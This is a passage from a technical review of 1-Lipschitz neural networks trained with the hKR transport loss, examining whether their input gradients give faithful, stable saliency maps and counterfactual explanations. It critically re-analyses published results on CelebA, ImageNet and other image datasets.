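| Position | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | A | A | B | A | B | B |
| Score | 2.6 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −1.6 | −2.6 |

Every image is now on the correct side by at least the margin. The average lead falls by 0.6, from 3.67 to 3.07, but the hinge penalty falls by $0.3\lambda$, so the new score has the lower loss if $\lambda$ is above 2. In 2020, Serrurier and colleagues stated that for well-separated classes the minimiser makes no errors for any $\lambda \ge 0$. This can't hold at $\lambda = 0$, where hKR is the pure transport problem that failed on their crescents, so $\lambda$ must also be large enough.

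They also proved that minimising hKR still solves a transport problem, except that images can now carry extra weight. Under the ordinary plan, each of the six images must send or receive exactly one unit, so some weight from position 0 or 1 has to travel to 6 or 7. Under the hKR plan, the images at 0 and 1 both go to 3, and the image at 4 supplies both 6 and 7. If the classes are equally common, an image can carry up to $1 + \lambda/2$ times its ordinary weight. This limit reaches double at $\lambda = 2$, the value at which the better score starts to minimise hKR. A large $\lambda$ therefore shifts the plan from pairing whole classes towards pairing nearby images.

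### From the plan to the gradient

Proposition 1 of Serrurier and colleagues concerns an optimal $f$, an image $x$ and its partner $z$. Between $x$ and $z$, the score falls by the full distance. It can't fall faster than one unit per unit of distance, so it could never make up for a slower stretch and must fall at slope 1 all the way. The gradient's length is at most 1, so the slope along this line can only be 1 if the gradient lies exactly along it:

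$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{x - z}{\|x - z\|_2}, \qquad z = x - t\,\nabla f(x)\ \text{ with }\ t = \|x-z\|_2 .$$

This holds for an image of class A, and the signs are reversed for class B. In both cases, the saliency map is a scaled copy of the difference between the image and its partner.

Proposition 2 adds the assumption that the classes are separable, so an optimal score is never negative on A or positive on B. Moving from an A image towards its partner lowers the score by one unit per unit of distance, so it reaches zero after a distance of $f(x)$. The point

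$$x_\delta = x - f(x)\,\nabla f(x)$$

therefore lies on the decision boundary. Corollary 1 states that no boundary point is closer. The reason is the Lipschitz constraint, since a score of $f(x)$ can't drop to zero over a shorter distance. The gradient thus gives the direction of the smallest adversarial change, and the score gives its size.

A two-pixel example illustrates all three results. Let the only A image be $(0.9, 0.9)$ and the only B image be $(0.3, 0.1)$. Their difference, $(0.6, 0.8)$, has length 1. One optimal score is an image's distance from the B image, minus 0.5. At the A image, the score is 0.5 and its gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The step in Proposition 2 leads from the A image to $(0.6, 0.5)$, halfway between the two images, where the score is zero. A second step of the same length and direction leads to the B image.

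*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) arrives at Corollary 1 in a different way. It states that, with a suitable distribution for the negative class, the minimiser of hKR approximates the signed distance function, which is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. If $f$ is a signed distance function, the step $x - f(x)\nabla f(x)$ leads to the nearest boundary point by definition.

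However, the nearest boundary point need not look like a meaningful change. According to *Pay attention to your loss* (2021), a 1-Lipschitz function, such as the signed distance function, can reproduce the decision boundary of any neural network. If imperceptible noise can fool an ordinary network, the signed distance to that network's boundary still satisfies Corollary 1, but its gradient points towards the same noise. Corollary 1 thus makes the map faithful to the nearest change of decision, but only Proposition 1 gives a reason to expect that change to make sense to a person.

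### How close training comes to the optimum

The propositions describe a perfect minimiser, and training may not find one. If the gradient really points to the nearest boundary point, a single step along it should fool the network as often as a search over many steps. In 2020, Serrurier and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on classifiers that detect eyeglasses in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. The single-step attack was FGSM and one of the searches was the Carlini–Wagner attack. The table gives the accuracy that remained at two sizes of change, measured in the 2-norm:

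| Network | No attack | One step, size 2 | Search, size 2 | One step, size 5 | Search, size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 98.0% | 90.5% | 32.1% | 83.0% | 13.2% |
| 2-norm-constrained, cross-entropy | 94.5% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 43.9% | 32.8% |
| 2-norm-constrained, hinge loss | 97.2% | 86.8% | 80.8% | 37.7% | 29.5% |
| 2-norm-constrained, hKR | 96.1% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% |

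Searching gained nothing for the hKR network at size 2, as Corollary 1 predicts, but gained 8 points at size 5. At size 2, it also gained little for the other two norm-constrained networks, but it gained 58 points for the adversarially trained network. Much of the agreement between the gradient and the direction to the nearest boundary therefore seems to come from the constraint, not from the transport loss.

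The loss appeared to have more effect on how the changes looked. The changes that altered the hKR network's prediction added marks around the eyes and the top of the nose on faces without glasses, and erased the glasses on faces that had them. For the other norm-constrained networks, the changes were visible but hard to interpret. This comparison is based on a few published pictures.

None of these tests checks the gradient against a known transport direction, but Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, did so for the pure transport problem. They started from the answer, choosing a 1-Lipschitz function made of several cones,

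$$u(x) = \min_n \bigl(\|x - a_n\|_2 + b_n\bigr),$$

and moving samples along the lines on which it falls at slope 1. This produces a second distribution for which $u$ is an optimal score. They then trained networks on samples from the two distributions, without access to $u$, and compared the networks' gradients with the true ones. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in the larger of their image spaces, with 12,288 dimensions, typically have a similarity within about 0.01 of zero.

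| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 cone | CIFAR-10, 16 cones | CelebA, 1 cone | CelebA, 16 cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on gradient lengths other than 1 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Exact transport between 4,096 samples of each distribution | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The penalty found the direction well. Spectral normalization did much worse, but its result is little evidence about 1-Lipschitz networks, because the network it produced wasn't 1-Lipschitz. On the CelebA pair with one cone, this network estimated the Wasserstein distance at 179, when the true value was 58. Apart from sampling error, no 1-Lipschitz function can give an estimate above the true value. The constraint probably failed because a convolution uses each pixel several times, so normalizing its small set of weights is not enough, as Serrurier and colleagues pointed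 out in 2020.

The design closest to the one behind the saliency maps combines orthonormal layers with sorting. Korotin and colleagues tested it only on artificial data with up to 128 dimensions, because Anil and colleagues had not provided a convolutional version. It performed about as well as the gradient penalty overall but did poorly on complicated functions. In four dimensions, its similarity fell from 0.91 with four cones to 0.31 with 256. These figures come from single training runs with the transport objective alone, so they do not show how well an hKR network recovers transport directions between classes of real photographs.

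### Gradient length and separable classes

Proposition 1 requires a gradient of length 1. The 2020 paper proves only that at least one optimal score has such a gradient almost everywhere, and its proof assumes the transport plan has a smooth density. A finite training set has no such density. In the six-image example, the score rises with slope 0.8 just before position 4 and falls with slope 1 just after it, so it has no gradient at the A image there. Korotin and colleagues prove that all optimal scores have the same gradient if the starting distribution has a density and the plan moves every part of it.

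A trained network's gradient may also be too short. To first order, the step in Proposition 2 changes the score from $f(x)$ to

$$f(x)\,\bigl(1 - \|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2\bigr).$$

A gradient of length 0.9 leaves 19% of the score, and one of length 0.5 leaves 75%. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024), which uses such networks to represent geometric shapes, warns that a 1-Lipschitz network trained only to fit distances can greatly underestimate them. The paper uses the hKR loss instead, partly because it raises the gradient norm.

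The published examples may show a similar shortfall. Serrurier and colleagues create altered faces as $x - t f(x)\nabla f(x)$. In theory, $t = 1$ reaches the boundary, yet they used $t = 10$ to open or close mouths and values from 5 to 20 to add moustaches. The scores may have underestimated the distance to the other class, or a face on the boundary may have looked too much like the original. Either way, the theory guarantees nothing about images moved past their transport partners.

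Proposition 2 also requires separable classes and a suitable margin. Any finite set of distinct images with one label each is separable, but images of opposite classes may be very close together. The 2020 paper requires the margin to be less than half the smallest distance between the classes, while the later paper allows up to twice the smallest distance. The looser condition is not sufficient. With one image per class, a distance of 1 between them and a margin of 1.2, scores of −0.1 for A and −1.1 for B give the same minimal loss as 0.5 and −0.5, but misclassify the A image.

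Serrurier and colleagues illustrate the propositions with two classes shaped like nested snowflakes, where the steps from random points ended on the learned boundary. Based on experiments, they also expect Proposition 2 to hold for overlapping classes. On the 22 CelebA labels they used, their network correctly classified an average of 81% of the faces with an attribute and 82% of those without it. An optimal score for separable classes would make no errors on the training images, but these are test figures, so the errors may reflect poor generalisation rather than a failure to reach the optimum.

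### Is a transport partner an explanation?

A *counterfactual explanation* describes how an input would have to differ for the decision to change. Serrurier and colleagues treat an image's transport partner as its counterfactual. They acknowledge that transport minimizes the average change over all pairs, so the change for a given image may not be the smallest possible. They cite *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021), which proves that transport maps can coincide with causal counterfactuals, the changes that would follow from intervening on a cause.

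That result holds for specific cases and for a different transport cost, the squared distance. Suppose A has images at 0 and 1, and B has images at 2 and 3. The total distance is 4 whether we move 0 to 2 and 1 to 3, or 0 to 3 and 1 to 2. The total squared distance is 8 for the first plan and 10 for the second, so only the first is optimal. The plain distance used in hKR therefore does not determine which image in B each image in A is paired with, although both plans move every image to the right. The gradient can show the direction of the change without identifying its destination, and the causal result does not carry over.

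For photographs, the line from an image to its partner runs through pixel-by-pixel blends of the two. If a network were exactly optimal for its training set, the partner of a face without glasses would be another training photograph, usually of a different person. By Proposition 1, the saliency map would then show every difference between the photographs, including the hair and the background. But the published maps concentrate on the features that define the label, so exact optimality on the training set can't explain why they are clear.

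A more plausible reason is that the network can't fit each pair separately and learns the changes that many pairs have in common. Differences in identity and background would then largely cancel, leaving the glasses. Among all possible photographs, a face without glasses might also be paired with almost the same face wearing them, and a network that generalises well might approximate the transport plan for this whole population. Korotin and colleagues' results are consistent with this account, since solving the transport problem exactly for 4,096 samples gave worse directions than a network trained with a gradient penalty. But the propositions do not prove that training finds this plan.

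The resulting maps can still be informative about a classifier. From the gradient for a cat photograph, Serrurier and colleagues conclude that their cat-or-dog classifier relies mainly on the colour of the eyes and the size of the nose, not on a complete concept of a cat. They based this on looking at the map and did not check it by altering those features separately.

### Many classes

With more than two classes, the network has one score per class, and each score separates its class from all the others. A step against the gradient of the goldfish score therefore leads away from goldfish and towards a mixture of the remaining classes rather than any single one. The propositions cover the two-class loss, but the ImageNet network used a variant that gives more weight to the wrong classes with the highest scores. Its training also used $\lambda = 500$ and $m = 0.05$, so correct classification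 counted for far more than the transport term.

Serrurier and colleagues concede that the counterfactuals are "less clear for the Imagenet examples" and suggest that a transport plan is hard to define for every pair of 1,000 classes. They go further in their appendix, stating that the model produces no significant counterfactual explanations on ImageNet. *Building explainable and robust neural networks by using Lipschitz constraints*, a set of undated slides by Serrurier, Béthune and colleagues, lists large multiclass problems among the method's limitations. The ImageNet maps still match human attention unusually well, so this probably does not depend on the counterfactual property.

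### What changes under the infinity-norm

According to the same slides, the theory is limited to 2-norm transport, and other norms are an open problem. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality also holds for infinity-norm distances, and an optimal score still falls as fast as possible between an image and its partner, but the gradient no longer points along the line between them.

Let $g = \nabla f(x)$. Under an infinity-norm limit of $t$, the steepest way to lower the score is the change

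$$\delta = -t\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

A pixel with a zero gradient can move by up to $t$ in either direction without affecting the score to first order.

For an A image $x$ with partner $z$ at an infinity-norm distance of $t$, the score must fall by $t$, the most the constraint allows. This requires

$$z_i = x_i - t\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\ \text{ where } g_i \ne 0, \qquad |z_i - x_i| \le t\ \text{ elsewhere.}$$

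The gradient therefore determines how the partner differs from $x$ only at pixels where the gradient is nonzero. The same holds for the nearest boundary point on the line, with $f(x)$ in place of $t$. If the gradient is nonzero at every pixel, its signs determine the whole change. Otherwise, a step that changes only the pixels with nonzero gradient may not reach the boundary.

In the two-pixel example, the A image $(0.9, 0.9)$ and the B image $(0.3, 0.1)$ are 0.8 apart in the infinity-norm, and one optimal score is the infinity-norm distance from the B image minus 0.4. At the A image, the score is 0.4 and its gradient is $(0, 1)$, because only the pixel that differs more affects the distance. Lowering the second pixel by 0.4 gives $(0.9, 0.5)$, where the score is still 0.2. Reaching the boundary also requires lowering the first pixel to 0.7 or below. The map leaves the first pixel blank even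 though the smallest change of class has to alter it. Under the 2-norm, the map was $(0.6, 0.8)$ and showed both changes in the right proportion.

Under the infinity-norm, the raw map is still useful because, for a small step along the signs, the absolute value of each entry is proportional to that pixel's contribution to the change in score. But it does not show how far each pixel moves, since all pixels with nonzero gradients move equally far. A sign map shows the movement, but it gives a negligible entry the same full colour as the largest one. The gradient of the ImageNet network of Lunk and colleagues has many small entries but few exact zeros, so its sign map would be coloured almost everywhere, even if the raw map looked sparse.

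## Measured comparisons with unconstrained networks

The published maps of norm-constrained networks look cleaner than those of ordinary networks, but a few pictures are weak evidence. Serrurier and colleagues also made a numerical comparison between 2-norm-constrained networks and unconstrained networks with the same number of layers and units. They trained the constrained networks with the hKR loss, the transport loss that should make the gradient point towards the other class. The images came from FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CelebA, Cat vs Dog (photographs of cats and dogs), and ImageNet. They define saliency as the absolute value of the input gradient.

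### What the measures compute

*μFidelity* tests whether a map predicts how much the score falls when part of the image is replaced. Serrurier and colleagues divide the image into a grid, pick a fifth of it at random and overwrite those cells with either zeros or random noise. Over many such choices $u$, they correlate the total saliency in the overwritten cells with the drop in the score:

$$\mu\text{F} = \operatorname{Corr}_u\Bigl(\sum_{i\in u} g_i,\ \ f(x) - f(x_{u\,\to\,\text{baseline}})\Bigr),$$

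where $g_i$ is the saliency at pixel $i$. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. A correlation ignores scale, so a network with small gradients can score as high as one with large gradients.

An exact map can still get a low score. In the three-pixel classifier from the beginning, the lead is $3x_1 - 4x_2$ and the image is $(1, 0.25, 1)$. Setting the pixels to zero one at a time lowers the lead by 3, −1 and 0. The absolute gradient is $(3, 4, 0)$, and its correlation with these drops is only 0.04, although the gradient of a linear classifier describes it exactly. Keeping the signs raises the correlation to 0.93, and multiplying the gradient by the image, which gives $(3, -1, 0)$, raises it to 1.

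Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, raise two further objections to fidelity measures. An explanation method can score well on a classifier that predicts at random, because the score doesn't depend on whether the predictions are accurate. A measure's baseline can also favour methods that use the same baseline internally. For example, a baseline of zeros favours the gradient multiplied by the image.

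*Stability* measures how much the map changes between nearby images. Serrurier and colleagues draw random neighbours of an image, compute their maps and average $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation between the pixel orders in the original map and the neighbour's map. A value of 0 means that the order stays the same, and 1 means that the two orders are unrelated. The neighbours lie in a ball of radius 0.3, or 0.15 for Cat vs Dog and ImageNet, but they do not state which norm defines the ball. The norm matters a lot on FashionMNIST, where a change with a 2-norm of 0.3, spread evenly, alters each pixel by about 0.01, whereas an infinity-norm of 0.3 allows heavy visible noise.

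A linear classifier's saliency map never changes, so its stability is perfect however inaccurate it is. Spearman correlation also gives every pixel equal weight, so thousands of nearly blank background pixels can swap ranks and worsen the score without any visible change. In addition to Spearman correlation, *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) reports the overlap between the $k$ most salient pixels before and after the change.

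The third measure, *human alignment*, uses ClickMe, a dataset that records which parts of about 200,000 ImageNet photographs people consider important. The score is the average Spearman correlation between the saliency maps and the human maps, divided by the average agreement among people. A score of 1 means that the network's maps agree with people's as well as people agree with each other. The score measures perceptual alignment, not faithfulness. A program that ignored the network and highlighted the centre of every photograph would probably score above zero, because photographers tend to put the object there.

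### Fidelity and stability on four datasets

The table gives results for plain saliency, with the constrained network first in each pair. Higher μFidelity scores and lower stability scores are better.

| Dataset | μFidelity, noise baseline | μFidelity, zero baseline | Stability, $1-\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.156 / −0.001 | 0.246 / 0.034 | 0.59 / 0.91 |
| CelebA (moustache label) | 0.244 / 0.052 | 0.325 / 0.082 | 0.51 / 0.77 |
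| Cat vs Dog | 0.091 / 0.080 | 0.121 / 0.079 | 0.58 / 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 / 0.004 | 0.147 / 0.049 | 0.60 / 0.74 |

The constrained network does better in all twelve comparisons. Its plain saliency also has a higher μFidelity than any of the five explanation methods applied to the unconstrained network on the same dataset. Across the five methods, two baselines and four datasets, the constrained network does better in 35 of 40 comparisons. Two of the five exceptions are for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. Grad-CAM makes coarse maps from the last convolutional layer. With the noise baseline, it scores 0.046 on the unconstrained network and 0.029 on the constrained one; with the zero baseline, it scores 0.068 and 0.048.

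The size of the advantage varies widely. On Cat vs Dog with the noise baseline, it is 0.011. Serrurier and colleagues averaged over 1,000 test images and give no error bars. If the scores of individual images had a standard deviation of 0.2, and the errors of the two averages were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.009, so an advantage of 0.011 could easily be due to chance. The large gaps on CelebA and ImageNet are much harder to explain by the choice of test images.

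Even the good scores are low. A correlation of 0.24 means that total saliency accounts for about 6% of the variation in the score drops, and the highest value in the table, 0.325, means about 11%. Part of the reason may be the discarded signs, as in the three-pixel example. Another reason is that the gradient describes tiny changes, whereas the test overwrites a fifth of the image. A network that is closer to linear over large changes will score higher, and its map will be a better guide to such changes.

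The ranking of plain saliency on constrained networks depends on the test, although Serrurier and colleagues also say that it is consistently among the best methods. With the zero baseline on FashionMNIST, it comes fourth of five, scoring 0.246 against 0.543 for Integrated Gradients and 0.479 for the gradient multiplied by the image. On CelebA, it comes last of six methods in the insertion test, which starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in order of importance. It comes first of six on CelebA in a test that restricts an adversarial attack to the most salient pixels and measures how large the attack has to be.

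The stability scores correspond to rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.49 for the constrained networks and 0.09 to 0.31 for the unconstrained ones. So the constrained networks' maps are more stable, but their ranking of the pixels still changes considerably between an image and a random nearby one.

### The comparison with SmoothGrad

Serrurier and colleagues conclude that constrained networks do not need SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy images, because plain saliency and SmoothGrad give equivalent maps on them. Their evidence is the 2-norm distance between the two maps:

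| Dataset | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.0075 | 0.070 |
| CelebA | 0.00031 | 0.14 |
| Cat vs Dog | $3.7\times10^{-8}$ | $4.1\times10^{-8}$ |
| ImageNet | $3.7\times10^{-8}$ | $4.3\times10^{-8}$ |

Neither the main text nor the appendix mentions normalizing the maps before measuring the distance between them. Without normalization, the distance depends on the size of the gradients. For example, the maps $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ are 1.41 apart, but dividing both by 100 gives $(0.03, 0.04)$ and $(0.04, 0.03)$, which are only 0.014 apart even though they disagree just as much. The 2-norm constraint caps the gradient's length at 1, while the unconstrained network has no cap, so some or all of the differences on FashionMNIST and CelebA could come from scale.

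On ImageNet and Cat vs Dog, the distances are tiny for both kinds of network, and the constrained network's is only 10 to 14% smaller. Such small distances don't show that averaging is unnecessary, because the unconstrained network has them too, and its SmoothGrad maps look different from its plain ones in the published pictures. The distances may be tiny because the noise was too weak. Its standard deviation was 0.2, and according to the appendix, the images in these two datasets were not scaled to between 0 and 1. If their pixel values spanned about 255 units, this noise would hardly change the image, and SmoothGrad would be close to the plain gradient on almost any network.

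The fidelity scores are more direct evidence against the claim. On the constrained ImageNet network, μFidelity with the noise baseline is 0.240 for saliency and 0.001 for SmoothGrad. On Cat vs Dog, the scores are 0.091 and 0.012. Two maps that differ only in scale would have the same μFidelity, so these maps must differ in pattern or in sign. The formulas in the appendix take absolute values for saliency but not for SmoothGrad. Positive and negative entries within a grid cell would cancel in the SmoothGrad total, which could remove the correlation even if the underlying gradients were almost the same. Signs may not be the whole explanation, because on CelebA the two methods score 0.244 and 0.248 despite the same difference in definition.

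The appendix also defines a scale-independent distance based on Spearman correlation. Computing it between saliency and the absolute value of SmoothGrad would answer the question, but the published comparison uses only the 2-norm.

### Agreement with human click maps

The human-alignment result is the most striking in the paper. Serrurier and colleagues used the code and procedure of an earlier study that had scored more than 100 networks, and found that their constrained networks scored higher than any of them. Some of the scores are:

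| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Human alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained ResNet-50, 50 million parameters | 70.0% | 0.57 |
| Constrained ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| ResNet-50 trained to match human maps | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| VGG16 | 71.3% | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| Swin, a vision transformer | 85.2% | 0.03 |

The constrained networks were trained without human maps, yet scored higher than a network trained to reproduce them. Adversarial training did not change ResNet-50's score, so robustness in general does not seem to be enough to raise it. However, the table does not give the norm or strength of the attacks.

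Serrurier and colleagues infer that their networks rely less on spurious correlations and better capture how people recognise objects. The scores do not establish this, because a network can use the same regions as another but have a noisier gradient. If a map's underlying pattern had an alignment of 0.54, the constrained ResNet-50's score, adding independent noise with 1.7 times the pattern's variance would lower an ordinary correlation to 0.33, the standard ResNet-50's score. Blurring both networks' maps before comparing them with the human ones would help distinguish the two explanations. If the gap mostly disappeared, the constraint would have removed noise from the gradient without changing which regions the network relies on.

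### Accuracy and other differences between the networks

On ImageNet, the constrained network classified 67% of the images correctly, compared with 75% for the unconstrained one (76% in the alignment table). Doubling the constrained network's parameters to 50 million raised its accuracy to 70%. The gap was smaller on Cat vs Dog, where the constrained network scored 96% and the unconstrained one 98%, and the two were nearly equal on FashionMNIST, at 88.6% and 88.5%. The constrained network took three to six times as long to train, but about the same time to run.

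The fidelity and stability scores on CelebA are for the moustache label, which applies to about 4% of the faces. The constrained network detected 86% of the moustaches and correctly classified 76% of the other faces, while the unconstrained network detected 47% and correctly classified 99%. Overall accuracy hides most of this difference. It is about 76% for the constrained network and 97% for the unconstrained one, although always answering "no moustache" would give 96%. With equal weight on both groups of faces, the constrained network is ahead, at 81% to 73%. The scores therefore compare classifiers that differ in how they trade misses against false alarms, as well as in whether they are constrained.

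The networks differ in several other ways. The unconstrained ones used cross-entropy loss, ReLU activations and batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread in the current batch of images. The constrained ones used hKR loss and GroupSort activations, with no batch normalization. The two groups also pooled neighbouring values differently. For ImageNet, the unconstrained network was a ready-made one supplied with TensorFlow, so its training recipe differed too.

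At least one of these differences, batch normalization, can make gradients noisier without any change in the constraint. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) found that adding batch normalization to convolutional networks greatly increased the fine-grained detail in their gradients. Some of the advantage in the tables could therefore come from leaving out batch normalization.

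Serrurier and colleagues include only one ablation, which does not separate these factors. On FashionMNIST, they compare two multiclass versions of the hKR loss, which reached 72.2% and 88.6% accuracy, but they report no scores for the maps. To find out what the constraint contributes, researchers would need to train an unconstrained GroupSort network without batch normalization and a constrained one with cross-entropy, then score the maps of both.

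None of the constrained networks used an infinity-norm constraint, so the results may not carry over to networks that do. If such a constraint makes gradients sparser, as Lunk and colleagues found with infinity-norm adversarial training, most entries would be close to zero and small changes could alter their ranking. The Spearman scores for stability might then get worse even if the visible part of the map stayed the same.

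### Maps from retrained networks

The earlier study by Fel and colleagues tested a different kind of stability, namely whether two networks trained on slightly different data give similar explanations for the same image. They argue that a good explanation should change little when that image is removed from the training set, because otherwise it may reflect a memorised example rather than evidence that holds for the class.

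They split the data into $k$ parts and train $k$ networks, each without one of the parts. For an image $x$ in part $i$, they measure the distance between the explanations from network $i$, which never saw the image, and from another network $j$, which did:

$$\delta_x^{(i,j)} = d\bigl(\phi_x^{(i)}, \phi_x^{(j)}\bigr).$$

The distances go into one set, $S^{=}$, if both networks classify the image correctly, and into another, $S^{\ne}$, if exactly one does. They ignore images that both get wrong. *Mean generalizability* (MeGe) converts the average distance in the first set into a similarity:

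$$\text{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \operatorname{mean}(S^{=})}.$$

*Relative consistency* (ReCo) tests whether explanations differ more when the networks disagree. It uses the threshold distance that best separates the cases where both networks are right from those where only one is. The best threshold has the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of each set on the correct side. Suppose the distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 when both networks are right, and 0.35, 0.6 and 0.8 when only one is. MeGe is 1/1.3, or 0.77. The best threshold puts five of the six distances on the correct side, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83.

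The two measures detect different failures. An edge detector that ignores the network gives every network the same map, so its MeGe is a perfect 1. ReCo detects this failure because the distances between its maps are all zero and no threshold can separate the two sets. Neither measure shows that a map is faithful. If all $k$ networks rely on the same watermark, maps that miss it in the same way can still score well on MeGe.

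Fel and colleagues found that 1-Lipschitz networks had higher MeGe and ReCo than ordinary networks at similar accuracy. According to Serrurier and colleagues, these 1-Lipschitz networks were not trained with the hKR transport loss, so the result suggests that a constrained network can have more reproducible maps without it, although other differences in architecture may have contributed. Fel and colleagues' study is also part of Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024).

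This is supporting evidence but not an independent replication, since Fel is an author of both papers and the measures are different. A limited search found no other group that had repeated either comparison. Fel also reports that, in user tests, saliency maps in general were good enough for spotting biases in simple settings but did little to help people understand a model in complex ones.

### Why a limited slope still allows abrupt changes

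A Lipschitz constraint limits the length of the gradient but not how quickly it turns. For a smooth function, a small change $\delta$ to the image changes the gradient by approximately

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues use this formula to explain why saliency maps are fragile. A Lipschitz constraint puts no bound on $H$.

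The function $f(x) = \sin(100x)/100$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because its slope is $\cos(100x)$. Moving from $x=0$ to $x=0.031$ leaves the output at practically zero but changes the slope from 1 to −1. A gradient of constant length can also change direction quickly. For example, the distance from a stored image of two black pixels has gradient $(1, 0)$ at $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ at $(0.1, 0.1)$. Both gradients have length 1, but the map changes from one bright pixel to two equally bright ones.

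In networks built from linear layers and ReLU, the input gradient changes only in jumps. Sarpong and Commey describe the prediction of a ReLU network as piecewise linear and its gradient map as piecewise constant, so an image that crosses from one piece to the next gets a different map with almost the same prediction. A fully connected GroupSort network has the same structure, with jumps where two units in a group change order. If the constraint keeps every gradient's length at or below $K$, a jump can be no larger than $2K$. That limit still allows the gradient to reverse completely, so it does not ensure that the map keeps its pattern.

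The transport argument does not remove the problem either. At a perfect hKR optimum, the gradient keeps its direction along the line from an image to its transport partner. It can still change direction off that line, where most random noise would move the image.

Ghorbani and colleagues found that small changes to an image can greatly alter the saliency maps of ordinary networks. They tested 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 (presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255), the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average. Carefully chosen changes altered the maps even more. In one photograph of a truck, such a change moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck without altering the predicted class.

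They stress that both maps are correct, since each shows the network's sensitivity at its own image, and that the fragility lies in the network. As a possible defence, they suggest training methods that restrain a network's nonlinearity, and cite Parseval networks, an early way to limit the slope. But the examples above show that limiting the slope cannot guarantee stable maps. The better stability scores of Serrurier and colleagues are consistent with some benefit in practice, but Serrurier and colleagues used random neighbours, so their scores don't measure the worst case.

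*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) relates the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights to the curvature of the network function with respect to the input. It shows that gradient maps are more robust when training settles in flatter regions of weight space. This result does not extend to vision transformers with softmax attention, where robustness depends on the entropy of the attention, meaning how evenly the network spreads it.

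A network's robustness certificate covers only its prediction. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a related method to certify the saliency map, and compares explanation methods on five networks, including convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Its results for plain gradients show that accurate location and stability are separate properties. At the input pixels, gradients were among the best methods at locating the relevant part of the image, but almost none of their pixels could be certified as robust. At the final layer, they were among the most robust methods but located the object no better than chance.

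### Smoother maps and faithful maps

Averaging gradients, as SmoothGrad does, makes a map more stable but moves it away from the network's own gradient. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove bounds for both effects. They show that changing one training example changes the SmoothGrad map by at most an amount that shrinks as the noise level $\sigma$ grows, while their bound on the map's distance from the plain gradient grows in proportion to $\sigma$. They also trained networks on two separate halves of ImageNet. The networks' SmoothGrad maps of the same image agreed much better than their plain gradient maps, but could look very different from the plain ones.

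They argue that the right balance depends on the purpose. Explaining why a particular network misclassified an image requires its actual gradient, including any oddities. But using networks to learn about the data, such as which part of a medical scan relates to a disease, requires a map that changes little when the network is retrained. If the higher MeGe of 1-Lipschitz networks holds for plain gradients, these networks would offer some of that stability without smoothing the map.

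The theory does not guarantee that smoothing makes little difference on a constrained network. For $k$ layers and $m$ pixels, Ye and Farnia bound the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps by $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt m$, where $\Lambda$ depends on the norms of the weight matrices. If all these norms are 1, $\Lambda$ equals $k-1$, and the bound for a 12-layer network on FashionMNIST with $\sigma=0.2$ is about 62. Two gradients of length at most 1 are never more than 2 apart, so this bound is uninformative. The bound also cannot hold for activations with kinks, such as ReLU and MaxMin, because at a kink SmoothGrad averages the slopes on both sides however small $\sigma$ is.

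Changing the network is an alternative to smoothing the map. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU with a version that bends gradually and trained convolutional networks on ten ImageNet classes. They measured how fine-grained each map was by its *expected frequency*, which is high for speckled images and low for smooth ones. Their *explanation gap* is meant to capture how far a method departs from the network's own gradient, and they estimate it by the change in expected frequency. All values are multiplied by $10^4$:

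| Network and map | Expected frequency | Explanation gap |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 |
| ReLU, SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Gradual activation, plain gradient | 0.202 | 0 |
| Gradual activation, SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.005 |

Changing the activation lowered the expected frequency by 48%, compared with 27% for applying SmoothGrad to the ReLU network, and the map was still the network's exact gradient. Applying SmoothGrad to the gradual network changed very little. However, when Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the networks to convergence, accuracy fell as the activation became smoother. Serrurier and colleagues also lost accuracy on ImageNet when they altered the network to get clearer gradients.

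The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so that result does not show that it explains the prediction well. The estimate also compares only the overall frequency of two maps. It would stay the same if the whole pattern shifted to the wrong part of the image, so a small gap does not prove that two maps agree.

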